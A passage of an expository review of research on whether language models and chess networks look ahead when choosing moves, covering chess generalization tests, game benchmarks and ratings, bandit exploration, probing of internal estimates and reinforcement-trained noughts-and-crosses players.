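There is a further gap between writing towards a word and playing a game. Claude writes every word between the start of the line and "rabbit", so nothing can get in the way. In a game, the opponent makes every second move. Take the position in noughts and crosses again, with X to move:

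```
X O X
O O .
. X .
```

X needs two more squares to complete the right-hand column. A network that aimed at this column the way Claude aims at "rabbit" might play the bottom-right square, with middle right as its next move. The column is a good target and the first move leads towards it, but the network has not accounted for O's reply, which completes the middle row first.

The difference can be put in a formula. Let *v*(*a*, *b*) be the value for X of playing *a* when O replies with *b*. A writer can in effect choose both, and needs only one good combination:

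maxₐ,ᵦ *v*(*a*, *b*)

Minimax lets X choose only *a*:

maxₐ minᵦ *v*(*a*, *b*)

In this position, the first formula gives +1 because X wins if O cooperates, and the second gives 0 because X can secure a draw by blocking.

Leela provides much better evidence than the language models, because it plays well against real opponents and the later moves it represents affect its choice of earlier ones. The evidence is weakest for the opponent's replies. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no special importance for Leela's choice. They suggest that the reply may have been too obvious in their puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. Cruz likewise found no significant direct effect for either of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the sequence, when that move had a square of its own,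 although probes could detect these moves.

The choice of puzzles probably explains some of this. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles with a fairly obvious reply, so their experiments were unlikely to reveal a comparison between replies. A better test would use positions like the one above, where a tempting move wins against every reply except one. Researchers could suppress the network's representation of that reply and run the rest of the forward pass. If the tempting move then became the network's top choice, the network must have ranked it lower before because of that reply.

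## How well do general language models play in positions and games new to them?

General language models such as GPT-5 and Claude train on many kinds of text, including chess opening manuals, forum discussions and game records. When one of them finds a good chess move, it may have worked the move out or recalled it from training. Outsiders can't check which, because the companies don't publish their training data.

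Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got round this problem by varying how likely a position is to appear in any text. They prepared 500 positions of each of these kinds:

- Common positions come from well-known openings. Each occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Unfamiliar positions arise after both sides have made ten random legal moves from the normal start. None of them is in the database, but they still resemble the early part of a game.
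- Composed positions don't come from games. A program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, and kept only boards that satisfied some basic rules.

The models received each position in FEN, a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row in a line of text. They had to reply with the best move and a short justification.

The researchers scored the moves by centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Stockfish evaluates the position from the mover's side before and after the move, and the loss is the drop in value, limited to between 0 and 1,000:

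loss = min(1000, max(0, value before − value after))

If White is half a pawn ahead (+50) and makes a move that leaves it two and a half pawns behind (−250), the loss is 300, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. A move with a loss below 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one with a loss far above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as losing by checkmate.

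### Illegal moves

The share of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became stranger:

| Model and setting | Common | Unfamiliar | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
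| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows use coordinates such as "e2e4", and the other rows use standard chess notation. In standard notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did slightly worse on composed positions, with at least 70% illegal.)

Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their best evidence that the models fail to generalize. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has mastered them might need more time in an unfamiliar position but shouldn't break them more often.

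Claude's numbers for composed positions are less damning than they look because the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. It hit the limit in 200 of its 500 answers because it had started to reason in free text instead of using the required format. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves is 54.3%, close to Gemini's. The 200 positions may have been unusually hard, so 54.3% isn't a fair estimate either, but the limit could explain most of the apparent difference between Claude and Gemini.

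Most of the illegal moves on composed boards, between 57% and 97% depending on the model, came in positions where the player to move was in check. The player was in check in 54% of composed positions, compared with 0.4% of common and 3.4% of unfamiliar ones. A player in check has to deal with the threat at once, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of composed positions with check but only 0.9% of those without, even though composed boards would never come up in a game.

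Every model also did worse on composed than on unfamiliar positions when there was no check, so check doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's error rate, for example, was 32.7% on unfamiliar positions and 51.7% on composed ones. By contrast, the chess-only network of Mészáros and colleagues made legal moves on 90% of its artificial boards. The comparison is rough because the boards differ, but it suggests that a transformer can learn rules that hold on strange boards and that general models haven't learned them as thoroughly.

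### Move quality and random play

A program that picks legal moves at random provides a baseline with no strategy. When illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all did worse than this program on every kind of position, except for GPT-5 on common ones. That is partly because the random program never makes an illegal move. When only legal moves counted, GPT-5 lost an average of 26 centipawns on common positions, about a quarter of what random moves lose. On composed positions, none of the three models beat random play.

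That last comparison may be unfair to the models. The random program's average includes the positions with check, which often have only a few legal moves, so a random choice has a good chance of being the best one. The models' averages leave out every position where they made an illegal move, and most of those were positions with check.

The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with two seconds of search per position. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss was about 14 times as high on its worst kind of position (53.7) as on its best (3.9).

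### More reasoning

GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. Moving from minimal to moderate reasoning cut its average loss by 72%, and helped on every kind of position:

| | Common | Unfamiliar | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average loss | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Tokens used per position | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
| Reduction per 1,000 tokens | 22.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

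With moderate reasoning, the loss on common positions fell to 12 centipawns, which Pleiss and colleagues compare to the play of advanced human players. On composed positions it was still 299, about the value of a knight or bishop per move. That is about 25 times the loss on common positions, up from about 16 times with minimal reasoning.

In one composed position, White is in check and should move the king to b6, after which Black can't stop a white pawn from becoming a queen. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal knight move that left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, it captured on d6 with the knight, which legally dealt with the check. But GPT-5 missed Black's best reply, a queen check that prevents the promotion, and the capture was 992 centipawns worse than the best move.

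Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning currently serves mainly to amplify memorization. Their figures don't support a claim that strong. The relative improvement was largest on unfamiliar positions. The reduction per token also had to fall, however the reasoning worked, because no reduction can exceed 100%. At 16,953 tokens per position, even perfect play would have given a reduction of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, far below the 22.5% for common positions. The growth of the gap from 16 to 25 times is better evidence for their conclusion. But Leela's ratio of 14 suggests that much of the gap comes from the positions themselves, although Leela may also do worse on boards unlike those in its training games.

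The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate novelty from difficulty. Composed positions have less material, vary far more in their number of legal moves, and depend more on short-term tactics than on long-term strategy. Without a human baseline, it is also unclear how much worse people would play on the same boards. For legality, the researchers cite Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in which experts and novices detected checks with error rates below 1% even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. This shows that people can cope with unfamiliar symbols, but the task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded board.

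Another limitation is that all the positions were written in FEN. An unusual position produces an unusual FEN string, which a model may split into tokens that were rare in its training data. The model could then fail because it misreads the board rather than because it can't reason about it.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar weakness when they tested models' evaluations of positions instead of their moves. They removed the pawns from chess positions, rotated the board by 180 degrees, and asked six models to evaluate both versions. Pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction, so without pawns or castling the rotation doesn't change who is winning. Yet each model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. The models often wrongly called the rotated position illegal. A model that evaluated positions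 by how the pieces relate to one another should have given both versions about the same value.

### Complete games

In a complete game, a model has to respond to an opponent for dozens of moves. It can't recall every move, because games soon reach positions that aren't in the databases. In 50 games that Pleiss and colleagues simulated, the share of known positions was lowest around move 30. But the new positions still have familiar pawn structures and piece placements, so complete games are closer to the tests with unfamiliar positions than to those with composed ones.

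*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) first tested models against an opponent that moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. On average, models trained to reason before answering won 45.4% of their games, while the others won 0.7%. The others lost most of their games through errors such as repeatedly giving invalid commands. GPT-4o mostly avoided such errors but still drew 90% of its games, typically because it failed to checkmate the random opponent within 100 moves. Not knowing which moves were legal can't explain this failure, because it could ask for a list of them on every turn.

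Small changes to the format also had large effects. OpenAI's o4-mini, with little reasoning, scored 73.3% against the random opponent under the standard conditions. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, its score rose to 96.7%. Such benchmarks therefore partly measure how well a model handles the interface.

Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against a chess program with adjustable strength. In these results, from December 2025, OpenAI's o3 with low reasoning effort had the highest Elo rating, 758, compared with an average of 611 for chess.com users. The rating is only a rough summary, because o3 scored 71.9% against an opponent rated 750, which on its own would suggest a rating above 900. Failures such as timeouts counted as losses, which may have lowered the estimate.

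In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 language models played over 800 games of chess, and none beat Maia-1100, a program designed to play like a human amateur. Most models received the list of legal moves because they couldn't play effectively without it. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, but the models in its ranking are from 2025 or earlier.

Liu and colleagues also tested separately whether models know the rules and whether they can find good moves. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for all the legal moves of a given piece, 98.5% of the moves it listed were legal, and it found 96.7% of the legal ones. But it solved only 14.0% of chess puzzles, which require a correct sequence of moves, so near-perfect knowledge of what each piece can do is not enough to find a winning line. o3 solved 55.6% of the puzzles, and Maia-1100 solved 74.6%.

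In another condition, the models received only the moves played so far, as Othello-GPT does, and had to work out the board themselves. The effect depended on the kind of model:

| Model | Legal moves, given the board | Legal moves, given only the game's moves |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |

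The researchers read some of the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 was trying to reconstruct the board in writing, which gets harder as the game gets longer. They thought GPT-4.1 was mostly guessing a continuation from the last move. It made just as many legal moves this way, but a smaller share of good ones. It may instead have kept making legal moves because lists of moves are a common form of chess text, so a model may have more practice with them than with FEN.

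### Newer models

Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play one another. Chessdom reported that the models in the first chess ranking received only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal, and that o3 won an exhibition tournament. The ranking itself uses many games between every pair of models because a short knockout tournament depends too much on luck, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. In early 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings. Google makes both models and helps run the platform, and both models have since had successors.

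More recent ratings come from ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. This selection is from a copy made in November 2026:

| Player and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
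| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

The finding that no language model can beat Maia-1100 is out of date, because the intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro lie well above its rating. The ranking of the top models is much less certain, because Gemini 4 Carbon has played only 13 games. Illegal moves have also become rare in ordinary games, and 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves were legal at the first attempt. It is unclear whether the newest models would do as well on composed boards, since Pleiss and colleagues tested none of them.

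The reasoning setting can affect a rating more than the choice of model does. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at its high reasoning setting and 623 at medium. More reasoning doesn't always help, though, since GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at low and 378 at high.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, plays at about the level of Maia-1100 even though it doesn't reason in writing before it moves. The chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same generation, is rated −500, and fewer than half of its moves are legal. According to Liu and colleagues, Carlini found in 2023 that a GPT-3.5 model could play when given the game in the usual notation for chess records, and later analysis suggested that it relied on memorized patterns. This fits Karvonen's result that a network can learn to play moderately well just by predicting such records. A composed position has no record leading up to it, so a model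 that relies on patterns in game records would get little help from them.

### Why the ratings don't match

The same players have very different ratings on the three scales:

| Player | LLM Chess | ChessArena | ChessBench LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | −122 | 1524 | 400 |
| o3 | 758 | 1948 | 1334 |
| Maia-1100 | not rated | 2220 | 1628 |

o3's rating in *ChessArena* can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's slightly higher rating on ChessBench LLM, because even random moves earn a rating above 1500 in *ChessArena*.

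An Elo rating predicts results only through differences. If *R* is a player's rating and *Q* the opponent's, the player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*)/400))

Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change the predicted results, so researchers have to choose where the scale starts. Liu and colleagues started every player at 1500. Kolasani and colleagues tied their scale to estimated chess.com ratings for the levels of a chess program. ChessBench LLM fixes the ratings of a few programs, including Maia-1100, and estimates the other ratings from games. The LLM Chess website warns against comparing ratings from different pools.

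Adding a constant to one scale wouldn't align it with another, because the gaps between players differ too. Maia-1100 is 696 points above random play in *ChessArena* and 1,228 points above it on ChessBench LLM. Under the Elo formula, these gaps predict scores of about 98.2% and 99.9% against random play. It would take hundreds of games to tell such scores apart, so ratings of very unequal players depend heavily on who else is in the pool. Test conditions also differ. In LLM Chess, o3 could request the legal moves but received no record of earlier moves, while in *ChessArena* it received the last ten moves but no list of legal ones.

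### Games without instructions

Even a composed chess position has familiar rules and a familiar goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games new to the player, who has to discover each game's goal by playing. People can solve all of them. Pleiss and colleagues note that the leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark was released in March 2026.

That result is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, revised its paper *ARC-AGI-3* in April and gave the best score at release as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July it reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026 it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

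The two scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses, the code around the model. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for models from every company, so 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other models. The 99.9% comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on at each step. In a long game, performance depends heavily on which earlier observations are still in that text. The higher score shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with this support, not what it can do alone or how much it later improved.

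Either score is hard to reconcile with thomastjeffery's claim that a language model can choose only winning strategies recorded in its training data. Training a model on similar games might teach it useful habits, such as testing what each button does, but it would still have to find out how each new game works and what counts as winning.

### From a score to a plan

A model that succeeds in an unfamiliar game is probably not relying on recall, but its success doesn't show how it chose its moves. It may compare the results of several moves, or try things and keep whatever seems to bring progress. In ARC-AGI-3, the model also runs many times and draws on what happened earlier, so a good score doesn't show that it can look ahead in a single pass.

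Failure is even harder to interpret. Claude lost points on composed positions partly because its answers were too long, and o4-mini lost games partly because it had to request the board. A network can also output a wrong move after its middle layers have found the correct one, as Leela did on the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied.

Better tests could narrow down the explanations without examining the network's internals. General models, unlike Othello-GPT, accept goals in words, so a researcher could show a model the same composed position several times with a different goal each time, such as to win, to lose as quickly as possible, or to get a particular knight to a particular corner. A memorized response to the position would not suit all of these goals. A model that did well at many of them would come close to meeting the condition for the theorem in *General agents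 contain world models*.

Even then, the information about future positions could be in the network's activations or in the text it wrote before moving. To find out which, researchers would have to alter the activations or the text and see whether the move changes.

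## Why does a model that holds the right information still choose the wrong move?

A model can play the wrong move even when the right answer is in its written text or its activations. Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap, but "knowing" means something different in the two cases. Anyone can compare a written answer with the move the model played. When a probe reads the answer from the activations, the model may never have stated it, and may give a worse answer when asked.

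### Correct calculations, greedy choices

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does after it writes the correct answer. They used a multi-armed bandit task, in which the model chooses among coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to divide them between the buttons that have given high rewards and those that might be better.

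A standard method for this is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each button *a* a score and presses the button with the highest one. In the paper's worked examples, the score is

UCB(*a*) = *m*(*a*) + √(1/*n*(*a*))

where *m*(*a*) is the button's average payment so far and *n*(*a*) is the number of times the model has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with every press. Suppose the model has pressed red four times and blue once:

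| Button | Presses | Average payment | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

UCB chooses blue, although red's average reward is twice as high. If blue gives 0.30 again, its score falls to 1.01 and UCB goes back to red. An unpressed button has no score, so UCB tries every unpressed button before it compares the scores of the others.

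The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, its calculations identified the correct button 87% of the time. But after correct calculations, it chose the optimal action in only 21% of cases and what the researchers call the greedy action in 58%. (These two figures may be shares of all decisions, since the row of results they come from adds up to 87%. In that case, about two thirds of correct calculations led to a greedy action and a quarter to the optimal one. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy actions.)

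The greedy action is the button with the highest score among those the model has already pressed. If the example also had an unpressed green button, green would be optimal and blue would be greedy. Once the model has pressed every button, the greedy action is also the optimal one. So every greedy error was a failure to try a new button. These errors don't show that the model couldn't act on a comparison between buttons it had tried.

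Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. When each button was tried once at the start of every game, Gemma 2 27B performed almost as well as UCB. Without this help, it tried only about 65% of the buttons by the end of games with 10 buttons and about 45% in games with 20, and it rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses.

Greedy play contradicts the model's calculation, but it doesn't always lead to worse results. In games with 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than UCB over 50 presses, probably because UCB has to use 20 of them to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues regard this advantage as an artefact of the short games.

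The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, however little reward that action had earned. When the researchers gave it histories in which one action occurred many times, it repeated that action in up to 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the 27B model. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from training on text, which rewards a model for continuing patterns.

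They then used reinforcement learning, with the payments from the buttons as rewards. The main results are for the 2B and 9B models, which both collected more than before. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. In histories with few repetitions, the share of its actions that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, though it stayed high after many repetitions. Adding a reward of one point for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

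Training on examples of UCB's choices worked even better on the buttons. Models trained this way did about as well as UCB, even when the examples left out the calculations. So models of this kind can learn to explore, but their original training had not taught them to. However, none of these experiments measured the gap in the 27B model before and after such training.

### What a probe reads and what the model states

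The gap between activations and moves is harder to measure, because there is no written answer to compare with the move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied it in three models whose activations are open to researchers: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- In a matrix game, two players choose action A or B at the same time, and a table of payoffs determines how many points each of them gets. The model played repeated rounds against an opponent with a fixed probability of choosing each action.
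- In a simplified poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet over three rounds. The highest card among the remaining players wins.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

The models had to answer with just a letter, a bet or a word, so they could not reason in writing first. Just before each answer, linear probes read hidden facts about the game from the activations. The researchers also asked the models about the same facts directly:

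| Game | Hidden fact | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | How often the opponent plays A and B | Probe |
| Matrix game | The Nash equilibrium (strategies that neither player gains by changing alone) | Probe |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Model's statement |

The method probably explains the exception. For the secret word, the researchers measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word, instead of training a probe.

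The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they learned from hundreds or thousands of games with known answers, while the models had to answer without any such examples. To check that the probes weren't computing the equilibrium themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the payoffs and past actions instead of the activations. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, while the probe did much better. So the activations contain the result of some computation that a weighted sum of the facts in the prompt could not reproduce.

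Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" to mean the best estimate that a linear probe can extract at that point. They don't assume that the model uses this estimate.

Some wrong moves happen simply because the model's estimate of its opponent is poor. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent, each with its own strategy, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. The estimates also responded less to new evidence as the games went on.

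### From an estimate to a best response

An accurate estimate of the opponent's strategy is useful only if the model combines it with the payoffs. One of the paper's prompts gives the model these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Suppose the opponent plays A 70% of the time. The expected payoffs are then

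A: 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32

B: 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21

so the best response is B. If *q* is the probability that the opponent plays A, then A is worth 4.9 − 9.7*q* points more than B. This becomes negative when *q* exceeds about 0.505, so the estimate only has to be on the correct side of that value.

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded estimate and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own policy. The best response did better in about 95% of 1,000 games, but this figure includes any gain, however small. For example, a model that gives the better action 99% probability still earns slightly less on average than one that always plays it.

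On a payoff scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama's own policy scored 34.4. The best response to the decoded estimate of that strategy would have scored about 97.5. In a game with two actions, a model would score 34.4 by always giving the better action a probability of about 67%, which is a poor result for such a small calculation.

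It is less clear that this result reveals hidden knowledge. The predictor that saw only the payoffs and past actions estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because counting how often the opponent has played A is nearly enough to estimate it. A short program that counts and then compares two averages would therefore also have beaten the models, without access to their activations. The models also did worse than the best response to their own stated estimates.

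### Changing the estimate

The payoff comparison doesn't show whether the decoded estimate influences the model's choice. To test this, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, so that the probe would decode a different opponent strategy. They then checked whether the model's policy moved towards the one it had when the opponent played that strategy. Since a policy can move either towards the target or away from it, the chance rate is 50%.

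In matrix games, the policy moved in the right direction in around 70% of trials. The rate was near chance for gpt-oss in poker (close to 50%) and in The Chameleon, where the measure of the secret word was already poor. So the estimate, or something closely related to it, has some influence in the matrix games, but the effect is far weaker than that of editing the board record in Othello-GPT.

The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Sobotka and colleagues edited only one layer, chosen because the probe worked well there. But a probe can work well in a layer where edits have no effect, as in the last two layers of Othello-GPT. Editing several layers might have given a stronger result.

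The researchers also tried writing the decoded estimate into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

### A preference for the letter A

One cause of the poor choices is a bias towards A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but when B was best, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely, even if the decoded estimate clearly favoured B.

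The bias is toward the letter A rather than the first option in the list, since the extra probability stayed with A when the researchers listed B first. Perhaps this is because A is a more common answer in the training data, though the experiment doesn't test that. Writing the estimate into the prompt made the choices more balanced.

Such a preference could by itself make a model play much worse. In an invented example, a model gives A a probability of 95% when A is better, but gives B only 40% when B is better. If each action is better half the time, the better one gets an average of 67.5%, almost exactly the level that corresponds to Llama's score. Sobotka and colleagues say only that the bias partly explains the models' poor play.

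### Good moves with false descriptions

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses. The models wrote reasoning and then a move. They earned rewards for using the right format, making a legal move and choosing an optimal move under minimax.

The strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, found a best move in 73% of positions when the prompt described the board in words, but in only 44% when the prompt drew the board with text characters. (A table that takes the best version of the model for each condition gives 75.6% and 50.3%.) A version trained only to make legal moves fell from 100% to 65.6%, so the model seems to have had trouble reading the drawn boards, which would lead to bad moves whatever it had learned about strategy.

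The model did almost as well on positions left out of training (77.1%) as on those included (78.7%), so memory alone doesn't explain its success with boards described in words. In positions with at least five legal moves, it chose a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random legal play. But it didn't treat rotated or reflected boards as equivalent, since it chose corresponding moves on them only about 57% of the time.

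In some cases the model chose a good move while describing the board incorrectly. Here X is to move:

```
. O X
X . X
O . O
```

The model correctly played the centre, which completed the middle row. But it had written that this square would help it win along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where O already held a corner.

Another of the paper's examples is less impressive than it sounds. Here O is to move:

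```
O O X
X X .
. O X
```

The model wrote that O should play middle right, that X would then have to block in the centre, and that O would win. But X already holds the centre, and O can't win. Nagar and Tan note that the move was optimal according to minimax, but so was the only other move, because X threatens to win at both middle right and bottom left and O can't block both.

Some bad moves also come with false descriptions of the board. In a third position, O had to block at the top of the middle column. The model wrote that the board was full and played in the bottom-left corner, which allows X to win on the next move.

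In the bandit task, models often chose the wrong action after calculating correctly. Here, they sometimes wrote a false description and still chose the right action, so it is risky to assume that the text a model writes before a move is the reason it chose that move.

### Boards that can't occur

Nagar and Tan also gave the models 5,000 boards that no legal game can produce. Probes distinguished these perfectly from legal boards at every layer tested. The models still answered with ordinary moves, as they did on legal boards.

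In this case the information has no visible effect on play, but that isn't much of a failure because, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge, nobody trained the models to point out impossible boards. The probes may also have relied partly on something simple, such as the number of Xs and Os, so their success doesn't show that the models represent which positions the rules allow.

The probes did much worse at classifying a position's strategic situation, such as whether the player has to block or can force a win. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 0.686 before the model was trained and 0.684 afterward, while the model's best-move accuracy rose from 8% to over 70%. Part of that rise came from learning to answer with legal moves, which the untrained model did only 11.7% of the time, but the model also learned to choose much better moves with almost no change in the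 probe's score.

Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the models rely more on cues in the prompt and did not teach them more abstract concepts. But their probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If the model works out during its written reasoning that it has to block, the probes would miss it.

### Unreadable, outweighed or unused

Sobotka and colleagues think it unlikely that a probe finds information in a form the rest of the network can't use. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations. Each part of a transformer starts with the same operation, so any part could in principle read the same information. They also found that the probes could still read it in the late layers, where the model forms its answer.

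Even if the network can read the estimate, it still has to calculate with it. In the matrix game above, the advantage of A is 4.9 − 9.7*q*. Both numbers come from the payoffs in the prompt and change from game to game, so the network has to multiply its estimate by a number it has only just worked out. The calculation may fail at this step. That would explain why putting the estimate into the prompt did not reliably help, since the network still had to do the multiplication in a single pass. Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini also fit this explanation. The best response to its own stated estimate improved on its play in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three, which require more calculation.

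This can't explain the bandit results, because Gemma had already written down which button to press and only had to repeat the answer. A better explanation is a competing habit, the model's tendency to stay with buttons it had tried. The preference for the letter A is even stronger evidence that a habit can override the right answer, because the preference followed the letter when the researchers changed the order. A general preference for safe moves may similarly explain why Leela overrides solutions found in its middle layers.

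The remaining possibility is that the probe finds something the model never uses to choose its move. The impossible boards show that this happens, and the weak effects of editing the estimate would also fit. Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would be one way for the gap to arise, since the model would still be failing to use accurate information available to it. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain lost points, but whether the model has a usable model of its opponent depends on which explanation is right. Removing a habit that outweighs the estimate should improve play, but if nothing uses the estimate, removing the habit would leave the model with no better basis for its choice.

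One could test this by cancelling the preference for A and then editing the estimate again. One way to cancel the preference is to average the model's policy over both assignments of letters to actions. If the edit then had a much stronger effect than before, that would mean the preference had been hiding the estimate's influence.

In one result, models seem to choose well without the estimate. When the two types of opponent differed in their payoffs, probes had the most trouble identifying the type, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the history and the payoffs. The choice may also have often been easy or made no difference. The task assumes that each type plays its equilibrium strategy. With the payoffs above, the opponent plays A about 50.5% of the time, which makes the model's two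 actions equally good. In games where the opponent's equilibrium strategy is always to play the same action, the history makes the best response obvious.

Nagar and Tan tried to find the layers where the model chooses its move. They used pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves, and transferred activations from one board to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the transfer. At layers 13, 17 and 21, it had no effect. They conclude that the model makes its decision in the late layers. But after a transfer in a middle layer, later layers can still get information about the original board through attention to the prompt, and so undo the change. The middle layers could therefore contribute much to the decision even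 though transfers there had no effect.

### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and Qwen3 and gpt-oss from 2025. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all now have successors. GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning and still had a letter preference, this time for B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing before answering, and most of the bias disappeared.

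For these three models, the researchers could compare only statements and choices, because the companies don't give outsiders access to the activations. GPT-5.4 mini's results suggest that the gap between stated estimates and choices has nearly closed in the simplest games but reappears when the games have just one more action. We don't know whether the newest models also have accurate estimates in their activations that they neither state nor act on.

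## Do written reasoning, search and training on results give a model the ability to plan?

The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied often chose badly between just two actions when they had to decide in a single pass. Looking several moves ahead would require a model to do much more in that pass.

A network's depth limits how many moves ahead it can look. Each position depends on the one before, as in replaying an Othello game, so every further move uses up some of the network's layers. The network also has limited room to store positions. A chess player with 30 legal moves and 30 possible replies to each has 900 positions to compare, and 810,000 after each side has moved again. A network can process a few lines of play at once, as Leela seems to do with two candidate moves, but its activations are a fixed set of numbers and can't hold hundreds of thousands of separate boards.

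When a model reasons in writing, each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, which runs through all the layers again. The model can therefore work out one position, write it down, and continue from there in later passes. This is a plausible reason GPT-5 played much better when it reasoned for longer.

### A search written out

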